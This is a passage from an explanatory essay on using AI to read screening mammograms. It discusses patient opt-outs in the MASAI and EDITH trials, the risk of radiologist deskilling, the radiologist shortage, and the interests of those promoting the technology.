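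Women seem much less worried when a radiologist stays involved. Only 172 of the 106,106 women screened for MASAI, or about one in 600, declined to take part. That is partly because women were included unless they opted out, and few people opt out of anything. The figure is also weak evidence of how women would feel about screening with no human reader. EDITH also lets women refuse AI, but those who stay in are not told whether it was used on their mammograms. The researchers plan to ask some of the women who opt out why they did so. A programme that let AI clear images with no human looking at them could likewise offer a human reading to anyone who wanted one. People might also feel differently about such a programme if they knew that AI alone would have cut recalls by almost half in Stockholm, since a recall frightens many women who turn out to be healthy.

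Loss of skill affects both how safe AI is and how welcome it is. Radiologists who stop reading most mammograms may become worse at reading the rest, and would then be less able to take over if the software failed. Some evidence of this comes from colonoscopy, where doctors search the bowel for growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI. In examinations done without AI, doctors found such growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may have contributed.

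Breast screening provides a good argument in the other direction. About one in 200 women in ScreenTrustCAD had cancer, compared with one in 13 of those the AI flagged. Radiologists who read only the flagged mammograms would see cancers far more often, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect and give them more practice at difficult cases. But they would also see fewer normal breasts and might lose their sense of how much healthy tissue can vary. Programmes could mix in some ordinary mammograms for training, though this would use up some of the time saved.

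The shortage of radiologists weakens the argument that the resistance comes from radiologists protecting their jobs, though they do have an interest in the outcome. pharmaphorum's *NHS trial puts AI for breast cancer screening under scrutiny* reports that the NHS has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. The work AI would take over is also some of their most repetitive. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists in screening programmes interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer. Radiologists also designed and ran much of the research that makes replacing them plausible. Gilbert, a radiologist, told the Science Media Centre that the "considerable manpower savings" in an earlier study of AI would help with Britain's staff shortage.

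Others have interests too. A critic writing in the New Statesman (2025) argues that the push for AI in breast screening comes from the savings from replacing doctors. Companies that sell the software gain from each reading it takes over, and some of them pay for the studies. These interests are a reason to give more weight to publicly funded trials, such as MASAI and EDITH, though they don't show which side is right about accuracy.

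When EDITH began recruiting, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed it but warned, in *Real potential but not a quick fix*, that it would not remove the immediate need for more radiologists. The College could be expected to ask for more radiologists, but its warning is correct for the next few years, because radiologists still need to examine the women whom the AI flags, and EDITH will not have a full count of the cancers it missed until the 2030s.
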